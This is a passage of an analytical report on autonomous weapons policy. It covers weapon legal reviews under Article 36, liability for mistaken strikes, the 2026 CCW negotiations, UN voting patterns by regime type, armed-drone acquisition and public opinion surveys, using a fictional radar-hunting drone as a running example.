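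A sensible hostile-act rule can also go wrong if software defines the threat too broadly. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission. A British inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, using criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world. The rule permitted firing at an incoming missile, and the crew fired in self-defence. The inquiry judged that the rules of engagement weren't robust enough to protect friendly aircraft.

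Software can mark a no-strike zone around a hospital, so protected sites seem the easiest to encode. But a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts, normally only after the enemy has ignored a warning. A drone without a communications link can't give that warning or assess the response. The safest setting keeps every listed hospital off limits, which is stricter than the law, but it doesn't cover a clinic that opened too recently to be listed.

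People are harder to define as targets than radars are. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a child crouched by a road who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so he authorised the snipers and machine gunners to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that AI should inform decisions to kill in close ground combat but never make them.

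His story only partly supports that conclusion, because the person who made the mistake had years of training, and Ramos himself thinks AI might have flagged contradictions in the reports. The story is better evidence against a common engineering shortcut, because a machine programmed to attack whenever three sources agree would also have attacked.

When there is little evidence of whether a person is a civilian, the default presumption determines how they are treated. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to state that customary law does not presume people to be civilians, but a July 2023 update reversed this. In software, the presumption would mean that a person the system can't classify is not a target. According to Lawfare, that year's changes were largely the result of criticism from experts and members of Congress.

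### Who has to review a new weapon

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers could reject the Plover outright, but they would more likely approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review their weapons, according to a 2019 article cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). SIPRI (2017), the Stockholm peace research institute, described the review procedures of nine countries, all democracies: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and six countries in continental Europe. But SIPRI relied on questionnaire answers, so its list could easily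 omit a secretive state with a careful review process.

The United States never ratified the protocol, and its weapons reviews predate it. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) traces its written requirement to 1974, three years before the protocol, and describes an Army legal opinion from the First World War on armour-piercing ammunition. The reviews help the United States comply with customary law and the treaties it has joined, which bind it regardless of the protocol. Israel, another non-party, has called reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare.

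The United States says it reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. On that view, the Pentagon could lawfully abolish its reviews by rewriting a directive. Buchan thinks a narrower duty to review weapons binds every state, because the Geneva Conventions require their parties to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law, which they can hardly do without checking a weapon before they field it. If he is right, the Pentagon couldn't lawfully abolish its reviews.

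Treaty membership is evidence against the hypothesis that democracies accept tighter rules. China and Russia have accepted the duty in Article 36, while the United States and Israel have not.

### What four states disclose about their reviews

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes a fairly demanding process in which military lawyers review a weapon when the ministry first funds its development, when it commits to buying it, and when the weapon enters service. Two lawyers sign each review. The ministry does its own review of equipment bought from allies, even if they have already reviewed it, because states have different legal obligations. In urgent cases the lawyers can give their advice orally and write it up later.

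The Pentagon requires an authorised lawyer to review each weapon, but the army, navy and air force each have their own rules for the review. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) covers cyber weapons as well as conventional ones. The air force's general counsel, rather than its chief military lawyer, does the review for some of its most secret programmes.

The British and American rules differ most for decision-support systems. Britain reviews software used to process target data, even if it isn't part of a weapon. The American requirement, like Directive 3000.09, covers only weapons and weapon systems, so such software could go unreviewed. Buchan argues that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that suggest people and buildings to attack, are "means" of warfare and so the kind of tool Article 36 covers, even though people make the final decision.

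China ratified the protocol in 1983, and Article 70 of its National Defense Law affirms its treaty obligations. But China doesn't publish detailed review procedures, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), which found little public evidence that Chinese arms makers consider the law early in the design process. Russia says its reviews follow established national procedures, according to the Lieber Institute.

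The Russian Federation argues that a state has no duty to publish the results of its reviews or to give anyone information about them, though it accepts voluntary exchanges of good practice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in its commentary that other parties can ask to be informed about a state's procedures. Both could be right, because the state may not be obliged to answer such a request.

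| State | Bound by Article 36? | Published procedure | Who reviews | Are the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes, in Pentagon and service rules | Authorised lawyers | Usually not |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, in outline | Military lawyers, two for each review | Usually not |
| Russia | Yes | Refers to national procedures without describing them | Not public | No |
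| China | Yes | No detailed procedure | Not public | No |

A published procedure doesn't prove that anyone follows it. In the early 2010s the British armed forces minister, Nick Harvey, told MPs that a review had found depleted-uranium ammunition acceptable under the Geneva Conventions, but no such review had taken place. Harvey apologised and ordered one, according to Article 36, a campaign group named after the provision. He also told Parliament that more than 1,800 weapons and systems had entered British service before the duty took effect for Britain in 1999, so they hadn't needed a review.

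The British lapse became public because a minister had to answer questions from MPs. Outsiders would probably not discover a similar lapse in Russia or China, so the two countries' records cannot be compared with Britain's.

Some governments also compare their review methods in private. Fourteen states attended a British forum for this purpose in 2015. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third meeting Australia convened, held in Geneva, where officials described how they review autonomous weapons. A stricter international duty to review weapons looks distant. According to Reaching Critical Will, the draft text at the 2026 UN talks only recommended legal reviews, and a few participants objected to this.

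### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

A single review works for an artillery shell because the shell stays the same afterwards. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, distinguishes offline learning, in which training ends before deployment, from online learning, in which the system keeps changing during operations. It argues that online learning makes a review before deployment meaningless. This goes too far, because reviewers can refuse to approve a weapon that changes its own behaviour. Buchan also lists milder options, such as allowing these weapons only for defence, only in predictable surroundings, or only under direct human control.

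Offline systems also cause problems, because armies want to retrain them on new battlefield data. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that testing can take longer than developing the next version. If testing takes six weeks and the company issues an update every two weeks, version four will be out by the time the lawyers finish with version one.

States and scholars disagree about which updates need a new review. Britain requires one for any change in a system's use or capability. Buchan would require one only for a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't count, but modifying defensive software so that it attacks enemy networks would. Australia has said it will extend its reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

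An update that raised the Plover's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would be a hard case. With 200 lorries in the search area, it would raise the civilian share of the objects marked for attack from about 5% to 22%, yet it would add no new function and an engineer might call it minor. Reviewers could approve a maximum error rate instead of a version of the software, as long as someone tested every update against that rate.

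Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. An adviser could point out a bad design before the company built more versions on it. But the company would decide when to consult the adviser, so the arrangement can only supplement a reviewer who can refuse approval.

### Who can be punished for an unlawful strike

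The law depends heavily on what people knew and intended. Suppose the Plover kills civilians in one of four ways:

- The commander wanted to kill civilians and drew the search area over a market. This is a war crime, and the drone's autonomy makes no difference.
- The commander knew that an update had made the drone confuse lorries with radars, and launched it anyway. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, so a conviction there would be harder.
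- The crew forgot to load the list of hospitals. Carelessness usually isn't a war crime, but a military code may punish it as dereliction of duty.
- Everyone followed the procedures and the drone still misidentified a lorry. Probably nobody has committed a crime, although the state might owe compensation.

The last case is the liability gap. GIGA describes a wider version, in which responsibility is divided so widely among programmers, manufacturers and commanders that none of them understands the system well enough to be culpable. This seems exaggerated, because a commander doesn't have to understand a neural network to know that it failed its tests. But GIGA is right that programmers usually work outside the chain of command and may never learn how a weapon used their code.

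Command responsibility doesn't solve this liability problem. Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol require commanders to prevent and report breaches by their subordinates, and can make a commander liable for ignoring information about a subordinate's crime. But in the fourth case no person has committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one. The commander's own decision to launch is a better basis for a charge, and Russia also ties responsibility to that decision in its UN papers.

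All four countries have criminal laws for the clearer cases. The United States has the War Crimes Act of 1996 and a military code that covers negligence. Britain, the only one of the four to have joined the International Criminal Court, made the crimes the court tries part of its own law in 2001. Russia's criminal code punishes the use of prohibited methods of warfare, and China's punishes soldiers who cruelly injure innocent residents in a war zone.

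### Control directives set in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes settling responsibility before the launch. Its model is the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want if they become unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would govern an autonomous system while people can't intervene.

The commander would first work with the system in simulation. Engineers would slow the simulation down for a weapon that acts too fast for people to follow, and speed it up for one that patrols the sea for weeks. Devitt argues that commanders are morally responsible only if they decide freely, know the likely consequences and are capable of the task, including the reasoning about probabilities it requires. A commander who received only part of the relevant information wouldn't meet these conditions.

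For the Plover, the directive might record the search area, the expected number of lorries, the accepted error rate and what the drone should do if its link fails. A commander who signed it could hardly claim afterwards not to have known the risk. But the signature could also protect the commander, because a carefully prepared directive is evidence of precautions.

Devitt herself raises one of the strongest objections, citing extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter because patients' conditions change in ways nobody planned for. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted and won't change its mind. This answers only half of the objection, because the battlefield can still change after the commander signs.

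She also considers the objection that commanders, unlike patients who sign directives, don't bear the consequences. She answers that commanders risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having done something they believe was wrong. The legal risk is real only if someone is likely to prosecute.

The ICRC wants effective human supervision, timely intervention and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A drone that its operators cannot contact does not meet the first two requirements. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* adds that users of such weapons likely won't know who or what the weapons will strike. On that view, a commander who signs a directive has approved a type of target without judging any particular attack.

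### How rarely prosecutions follow

Democracies seldom prosecute anyone for a mistaken strike. When an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the crew had taken off without loading the list of protected sites. Military investigators found that personnel had violated both the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military took administrative or disciplinary action against sixteen people but brought no criminal charges, and the Pentagon argued that an unintentional attack was not a war crime.

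German prosecutors reached a similar result over a 2009 airstrike near the same city. They dropped the case against the colonel who ordered the strike because he believed that only insurgents were present. The father of two boys who died took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2021 that the investigation had been adequate.

The US Air Force charged a pilot with manslaughter for mistakenly bombing Canadian soldiers in 2002. It later dropped that charge, found him guilty of dereliction of duty, and fined him $5,672. The victims were allied troops, whose government could press for answers much more effectively than an Afghan family could.

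Deliberate killings lead to convictions more often. An American court-martial sentenced a soldier to life in prison in 2013 for murdering 16 Afghan villagers. But Britain examined thousands of allegations of abuse in Iraq over more than ten years, and the International Criminal Court's prosecutor noted in 2020 that it hadn't sent a single case to prosecutors. The US Justice Department first brought charges under the War Crimes Act in 2023, against four men fighting for Russia.

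Russia's record in Ukraine looks worse. In 2022 President Putin gave an honorary title to a brigade that Ukraine accused of killing civilians in Bucha, and Russia's deliberate drone attacks on civilians have led to no widely reported convictions. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its courts have had little opportunity to apply its law to a modern airstrike.

There appears to be no public case in which a prosecution, or the fear of one, changed the design of an AI weapon or the requirements its supplier had to meet. The nearest examples involve weaker pressures than prosecution. After the Kunduz attack, an internal investigation led American commanders to order crews to load lists of protected sites before take-off, which is the kind of setting an autonomous drone would need.

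An older example comes from the First World War, when American pilots hesitated to use armour-piercing ammunition even though Army lawyers had approved it. They feared that the Germans would punish them for using it if they were captured.

Democracies and autocracies do not clearly differ in whether they have the relevant laws or punish their own side for mistaken strikes. They probably do differ in how they enforce the law against deliberate crimes, although the evidence comes from a few wars. They differ most clearly in whether outsiders can find out the facts. The Pentagon published a redacted version of its Kunduz report, and a bereaved father could take Germany to court. By contrast, Russia withdrew its acceptance of the fact-finding commission created under Additional Protocol I in 2019.

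Democracies can also resist outside scrutiny when it threatens their own forces. In 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, whose investigation in Afghanistan covered American personnel. In 2023, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Putin, Russia put the prosecutor's successor on its wanted list.

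## Treaty votes, weapons adoption and public opinion across many states

Records that cover many countries are more likely to isolate the effect of regime type than a comparison of two or three national texts. Nearly every government has voted on autonomous weapons at the UN, about 100 have military drone programmes, and pollsters have asked people in nine countries the same questions about military AI. But none of these records measures how states specify a weapon's objectives, and some measure things only distantly related to it.

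### The review conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts, chaired by the Netherlands, to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries took that view.

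The experts agreed on a text in September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister presented it as a deal among 128 countries (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026), but Løvold calls it heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

The parties then met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, which could have turned the experts' work into treaty negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The table shows how the wording weakened over the week, according to Løvold.

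| When | Wording under discussion | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Agreement on any of the operative parts |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" | A firm promise of new rules |
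| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The promise of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Negotiation, prohibitions and restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version. According to Jurist, the experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

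### Who blocked the mandate, and who wanted it

News reports such as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blame both the United States and Russia, but the two acted differently. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and in the last hours it reportedly refused to accept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States argued for voluntary norms and, according to Løvold, helped weaken the text in September and November.

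Løvold favours a treaty, and much of the bargaining was private. Still, there is stronger evidence that Russia refused the final compromise than that the United States would have refused it alone. Under a consensus rule, a government that shares Russia's preference can let Russia block an agreement, so the record doesn't show what the United States would have done if Russia had accepted.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Delegates suspected that this was a bargaining tactic. Political scientists usually associate the tactic with democracies, whose negotiators can blame a legislature that might refuse to ratify, but an autocracy's negotiators can apparently blame their foreign ministry just as effectively.

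During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a weaker claim. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up 77% of its members. But a government that is open to negotiations hasn't accepted any particular rule, and might oppose the one that results.

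Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. V-Dem classifies six of them as democracies and Mexico as an electoral autocracy close to the boundary with democracy. About half of the countries V-Dem covers are democracies, so democracies are overrepresented among these seven states.

Regime type could explain this, but none of the seven is a leading developer of military AI, so they would give up less than the United States or Russia. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the reluctant countries were those that have the technology. Pakistan, an electoral autocracy, also pressed for action, warning that the convention's credibility depended on the decision. Military capability therefore explains better than regime type who blocked the mandate, since the two main opponents both have large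 weapons programmes but have very different governments.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a text there. It has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, first in its disarmament committee (the First Committee) and a few weeks later in the full Assembly. The figures show votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

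| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports another total, which matches none of these votes and probably comes from the committee's vote in autumn 2026. Small changes in the totals mean little, since the number in favour changed by 5 to 12 within a few weeks of each committee vote, mostly because different delegations were present.

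The abstentions and votes against are more informative. The next table groups those cast on 1 December 2025 by V-Dem's regime categories for the same year. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the votes.

| V-Dem category | Countries in category | Voted against | Abstained | Share against or abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
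| Liberal democracy | 31 | None | None | 0 of 31, or 0% |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | Israel, United States | Argentina, Poland | 4 of 56, or 7% |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | Burundi, Russia | Iran, Nicaragua, Türkiye | 5 of 57, or 9% |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | Belarus, North Korea | China, Saudi Arabia | 4 of 35, or 11% |

The share of states withholding support rises steadily from the most democratic category to the least. When the categories are combined, 4 of 87 democracies (4.6%) and 9 of 92 autocracies (9.8%) withheld support. Autocracies were about twice as likely to do so, but the numbers are tiny. If 13 countries were drawn at random from V-Dem's 179, a split at least this uneven would come up about a quarter of the time.

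The large majority is also evidence against a strong regime effect. Sixteen of the UN's 193 members didn't vote, and V-Dem's list includes a few territories without a UN seat, such as Hong Kong. Even if all of these were autocracies, about 60 autocracies would still have voted for the resolution.

The count of zero for liberal democracies depends on the year. According to Nord and colleagues, Israel lost that status in 2023 and the United States in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania still have it, and all three abstained in 2024, along with Poland, Romania and Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, 2024). None of the six abstained in 2023, and only Poland did in 2025. The six range from liberal democracy to electoral autocracy, but all are close to Russia and have reason to fear it, and this shared threat explains their votes better than regime type does.

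Individual countries have also changed their votes without a matching change of regime. India voted against the resolution in 2023 (Human Rights Watch (2024)), abstained in 2024, and did neither in 2025. The United States voted yes under Joe Biden in 2023 and 2024, then no under Donald Trump in 2025. V-Dem downgraded the country in the same year, but the downgrade need not explain the switch. A president chooses how his diplomats vote, and Trump preferred voluntary norms. He could have given the same instruction if Congress and the courts had been as strong as ever.

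### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

Governments have also endorsed several non-binding texts. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in February 2023 and revised it that November. Endorsing states promise to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, give systems explicit and well-defined uses, test them, and be able to deactivate those that behave in unintended ways. The November version dropped an earlier provision on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

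Nearly 60 states had endorsed the American declaration by the end of 2024. Most were democracies, and a large share were American allies. The endorsers also included Hungary, Singapore and Türkiye, which V-Dem classifies as electoral autocracies, and Bahrain and Morocco, which it classifies as closed autocracies. Brazil and South Africa, both democracies outside the American alliances, had not endorsed it. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if governments endorsed the declaration because of their relations with the United States. Türkiye, a NATO member, endorsed it but abstained on all three UN resolutions.

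The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a short call to action. About 60 countries endorsed the more detailed blueprint from the Seoul summit in 2024. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles that affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons.

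| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| American declaration, 2023 | Sponsor | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |
| UN resolution, 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |
| UN resolution, 2024 | For | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
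| REAIM principles, 2026 | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |

The two autocracies voted consistently at the UN, while the democracy changed sides. By early 2026 none of the three was endorsing new texts on the subject. In 2024 the democracy accepted international principles and the two autocracies didn't, so an observer who looked only at that year could easily have attributed the difference to regime type.

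### What a vote reveals about a weapon

A vote is at most imperfect evidence of which international process a government wants, at that moment and in that forum. For example, the 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing their draft "with a view to future negotiations". A government could vote for that while hoping that the negotiations would never start, or would fail.

A country's votes tell us almost nothing about how it specifies its weapons. Suppose a country flies the Plover, the fictional radar-hunting drone, without a communications link. It could vote for all three resolutions without changing the drone's target list, its confidence threshold or what it does when it finds nothing. Another country could vote against them and still require an operator to confirm every strike. China abstains although it has proposed a ban of its own, and Russia votes against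 although it accepts most of the usual means of human control in its UN papers.

The clearest example is a resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which the Assembly voted on the same day in December 2025. It calls on states to maintain "human control and oversight" over the systems that command nuclear weapons until those weapons are eliminated. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists France, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine opponents, along with Russia and North Korea. Yet the three Western governments had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

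Their votes don't show that they have abandoned the promise. The resolution covers whole command and communication systems, while the promise concerned decisions about using the weapons. Nuclear states also often vote against texts that refer to eliminating their arsenals. A researcher who coded the vote as "opposes human control" would have been wrong about at least two of the three states, and probably all three.

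A more useful dataset would code the national rules, for instance whether an operator must be able to abort an attack. Researchers often use votes because they are public, dated and available for nearly every country, unlike rules on what a weapon must do when it loses its radio link.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Joint statements by the United States and China about human control are harder to dismiss than a vote because each government knows the other will quote them. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The understanding covers only that decision, which no leader had any obvious wish to hand over to AI. It doesn't cover the warning systems that inform the decision or any conventional weapon.

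The two countries are at opposite ends of many measures of democracy, so their agreement suggests that human control of nuclear launch doesn't depend on elections. Each leader can have his own reasons for wanting to make the decision himself.

Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, but accounts of the talks differ. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump said, without giving details, that the two agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and that the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control". According to Voice of America, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

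If the two governments wrote it down, Bessent's version would be much broader than the Lima understanding, because it would cover the choice of a target for an airstrike as well as a nuclear launch. But a commander who launches the Plover is also "involved", and both governments already accept that kind of control in some of their own texts. They could therefore announce such a rule without changing any weapon.

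### Which regimes acquire armed drones

By Sauer and Schörnig's count, most countries with medium or heavy drones in 2011 were democracies. In *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann modelled which countries pursued or obtained armed drones each year from 1994 to 2019. They found, however, that from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely to do so than democracies.

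Their explanation is mainly about supply. China began exporting armed drones around 2011, while the United States restricted its own exports, partly because of an international agreement on missile technology. By their count, 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of them bought from China. Many autocracies may have wanted armed drones earlier but found nobody willing to sell. In that case, the statistical link between autocracy and armed drones results partly from American and Chinese export policy, and it could reverse again if a large democratic supplier relaxed its rules.

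Büyüksavaş's master's thesis, *An Analysis on Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles (UCAVs)* (2021), tests the casualty-aversion argument, which predicts instead that countries with more accountable leaders will have more armed drones. The thesis used import and export figures from the UN Register of Conventional Arms in two stages of linear regression. One stage compared types of autocracy, such as rule by a single strongman or by the military, and the other compared levels of democracy.

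The thesis found no statistically significant difference among the types of autocracy, but some support for the expected relationship across levels of democracy. This seems to conflict with the finding by Horowitz and his colleagues, but they studied whether a country sought or obtained any armed drones, while Büyüksavaş measured the volume of trade. A few large democratic exporters or buyers could produce a positive relationship between democracy and trade volume even if more autocracies were joining the market.

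The trade data also have serious gaps, which the thesis acknowledges. Governments report to the register voluntarily, and buyers and sellers often give different numbers for the same trade. The register leaves out drones that a country builds for itself, so it doesn't count American Reapers delivered to the US Air Force, although the United States has one of the world's largest armed drone fleets.

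Even perfect data on acquisition would be a weak proxy for goals. Poland and Ethiopia have both bought the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone that a crew flies remotely. A dataset would record one purchase by a democracy and one by an autocracy, but it would omit the rules that might differ between them, such as who may authorise a strike, what counts as a valid target, and how sure the crew must be before firing.

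Most armed drones in these datasets also leave the choice of target to a person, so the results can't show which governments prefer autonomy. If an air force later updated a drone it already owned with software that picks targets by itself, the drone's specification would change but the acquisition data would not.

### Nine publics and six uses of AI

The argument that voters make democracies stricter depends on what voters think, and the best comparative evidence on that is a recent survey. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) preregistered their hypotheses, and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Finland, Taiwan and China.

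Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 to 7. The uses vary in whether they involve lethal force and how much the machine does by itself.

| | AI supports a decision | A human stays in the loop | AI acts autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
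| Lethal | Identifies potential targets for air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In all nine countries, autonomous lethal force had the least support, and people on average preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the machine did more, with the largest drop when no human was in the loop.

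Even so, few of the publics were opposed on average. Autonomous lethal force scored below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. The midpoint of that scale is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5. The question described a defensive system on a battlefield, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more resistance.

General optimism about AI predicted support best. Each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, on average, across the six uses. For favourable views of military force, the increase was 0.17 per point. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with the six-use average, but it did predict lower support for autonomous lethal force. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military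 use, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Some may believe their own army needs AI because it is dangerous.

Threat also had a small effect here. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. The slope was about 0.05, so moving from full trust to complete distrust would raise support by 0.3 points.

These results qualify the accountability argument. Voters in the eight democracies are least comfortable with the weapon that most human-control requirements address, which gives ministers a reason to keep a person involved. But most of these publics are lukewarm rather than hostile, so a minister who approved such a weapon might suffer little political damage unless something went badly wrong. The survey provides no evidence about whether these attitudes would change anyone's vote.

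### China compared with the democracies

Support for the six uses was higher in China than in the European countries, and Chinese respondents distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. Taiwan, a democracy, showed the same pattern, which makes regime type a weaker explanation than it would seem from comparing China only with Germany or France. China and Taiwan share a language and much of their culture, and each has reason to think about a war with the other.

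Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, and the rest was between people in the same country. The variances that Jungherr and colleagues report imply that a typical country differed from the overall average by about 0.28 points on the seven-point scale, while a typical respondent differed from their national average by about 1.25. Regime type, wealth, alliances, history and all other differences between countries could together explain no more than that 5%.

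Adjusting for individual attitudes, such as optimism about AI, removes about half of the variation between countries. This suggests that countries differ partly because some have more AI optimists than others. Regime type could still matter, because a government that controls the media could create optimism about AI. Adjusting for optimism would then remove part of the regime's effect.

The bigger problem is that China is the only autocracy in the sample. In a statistical model, a variable for autocracy would equal 1 for China and 0 for the other eight countries, so it would be identical to a variable for being China. Interviewing more people in the same nine countries would make the estimates of opinion in each country more precise, but it could not separate the effect of autocracy from the effect of anything else distinctive about China.

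Adding Russia, Türkiye, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia to the nine-country survey would help, as would adding democracies that have similar incomes or face similar threats. Even then, people in an autocracy may hesitate to criticise the armed forces in an online questionnaire, which would make support look higher than it is. The survey used direct questions, but researchers sometimes avoid this problem by asking respondents only how many items on a list they agree with, not which ones.

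Even with better sampling, opinion surveys alone couldn't show whether the accountability argument is right. The argument requires democratic governments to pay more attention to public opinion than autocratic ones do, but it doesn't require their citizens to dislike autonomous weapons more. Regime type could therefore have a large effect on weapons even if opinions in China and Germany were identical, or no effect even if they differed.

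### Experiments on threat, blame and trust

Survey experiments can show what changes people's minds, because they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a scenario. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz found that Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depended on context. They were more supportive of developing the weapons when told that other countries or armed groups might do so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Both effects would push an elected government towards looser requirements when it would most want to use the weapons.

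According to Jungherr and colleagues, later work by Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey (2026) found that some people object on principle and others because they expect bad results. A specification could satisfy those who expect bad results by requiring a lower error rate, but it could satisfy those who object on principle only by requiring a human decision.

In another experiment, reported in *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015), James Igoe Walsh described military operations with bad outcomes to American respondents. They still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapon was autonomous, but they also assigned responsibility to its designers and programmers. If real voters react the same way, they would still blame a minister for a wrongful strike by an autonomous weapon.

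All of these respondents were American, and reading about a fictional strike is very different from watching the aftermath of a real one on the news. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, used a wider sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI.

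People with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much, while those with the least experience were slightly averse to it. Over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short training course might make operators worse at catching the machine's mistakes, which matters for designing human control. Armies also vary in how much their operators know about AI, so a comparison of regimes could easily miss experience as a source of differences between them.

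There is less evidence about officials. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 690 local officials in the United States for a 2021 article and found that those more familiar with AI were more likely to approve of several uses, including military surveillance. But colonels, engineers and lawyers write the requirements for drones, not local officials, and there appears to be no public survey of these professions that uses the same questions in both democracies and autocracies.

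## How AI-enabled weapons have been used in war

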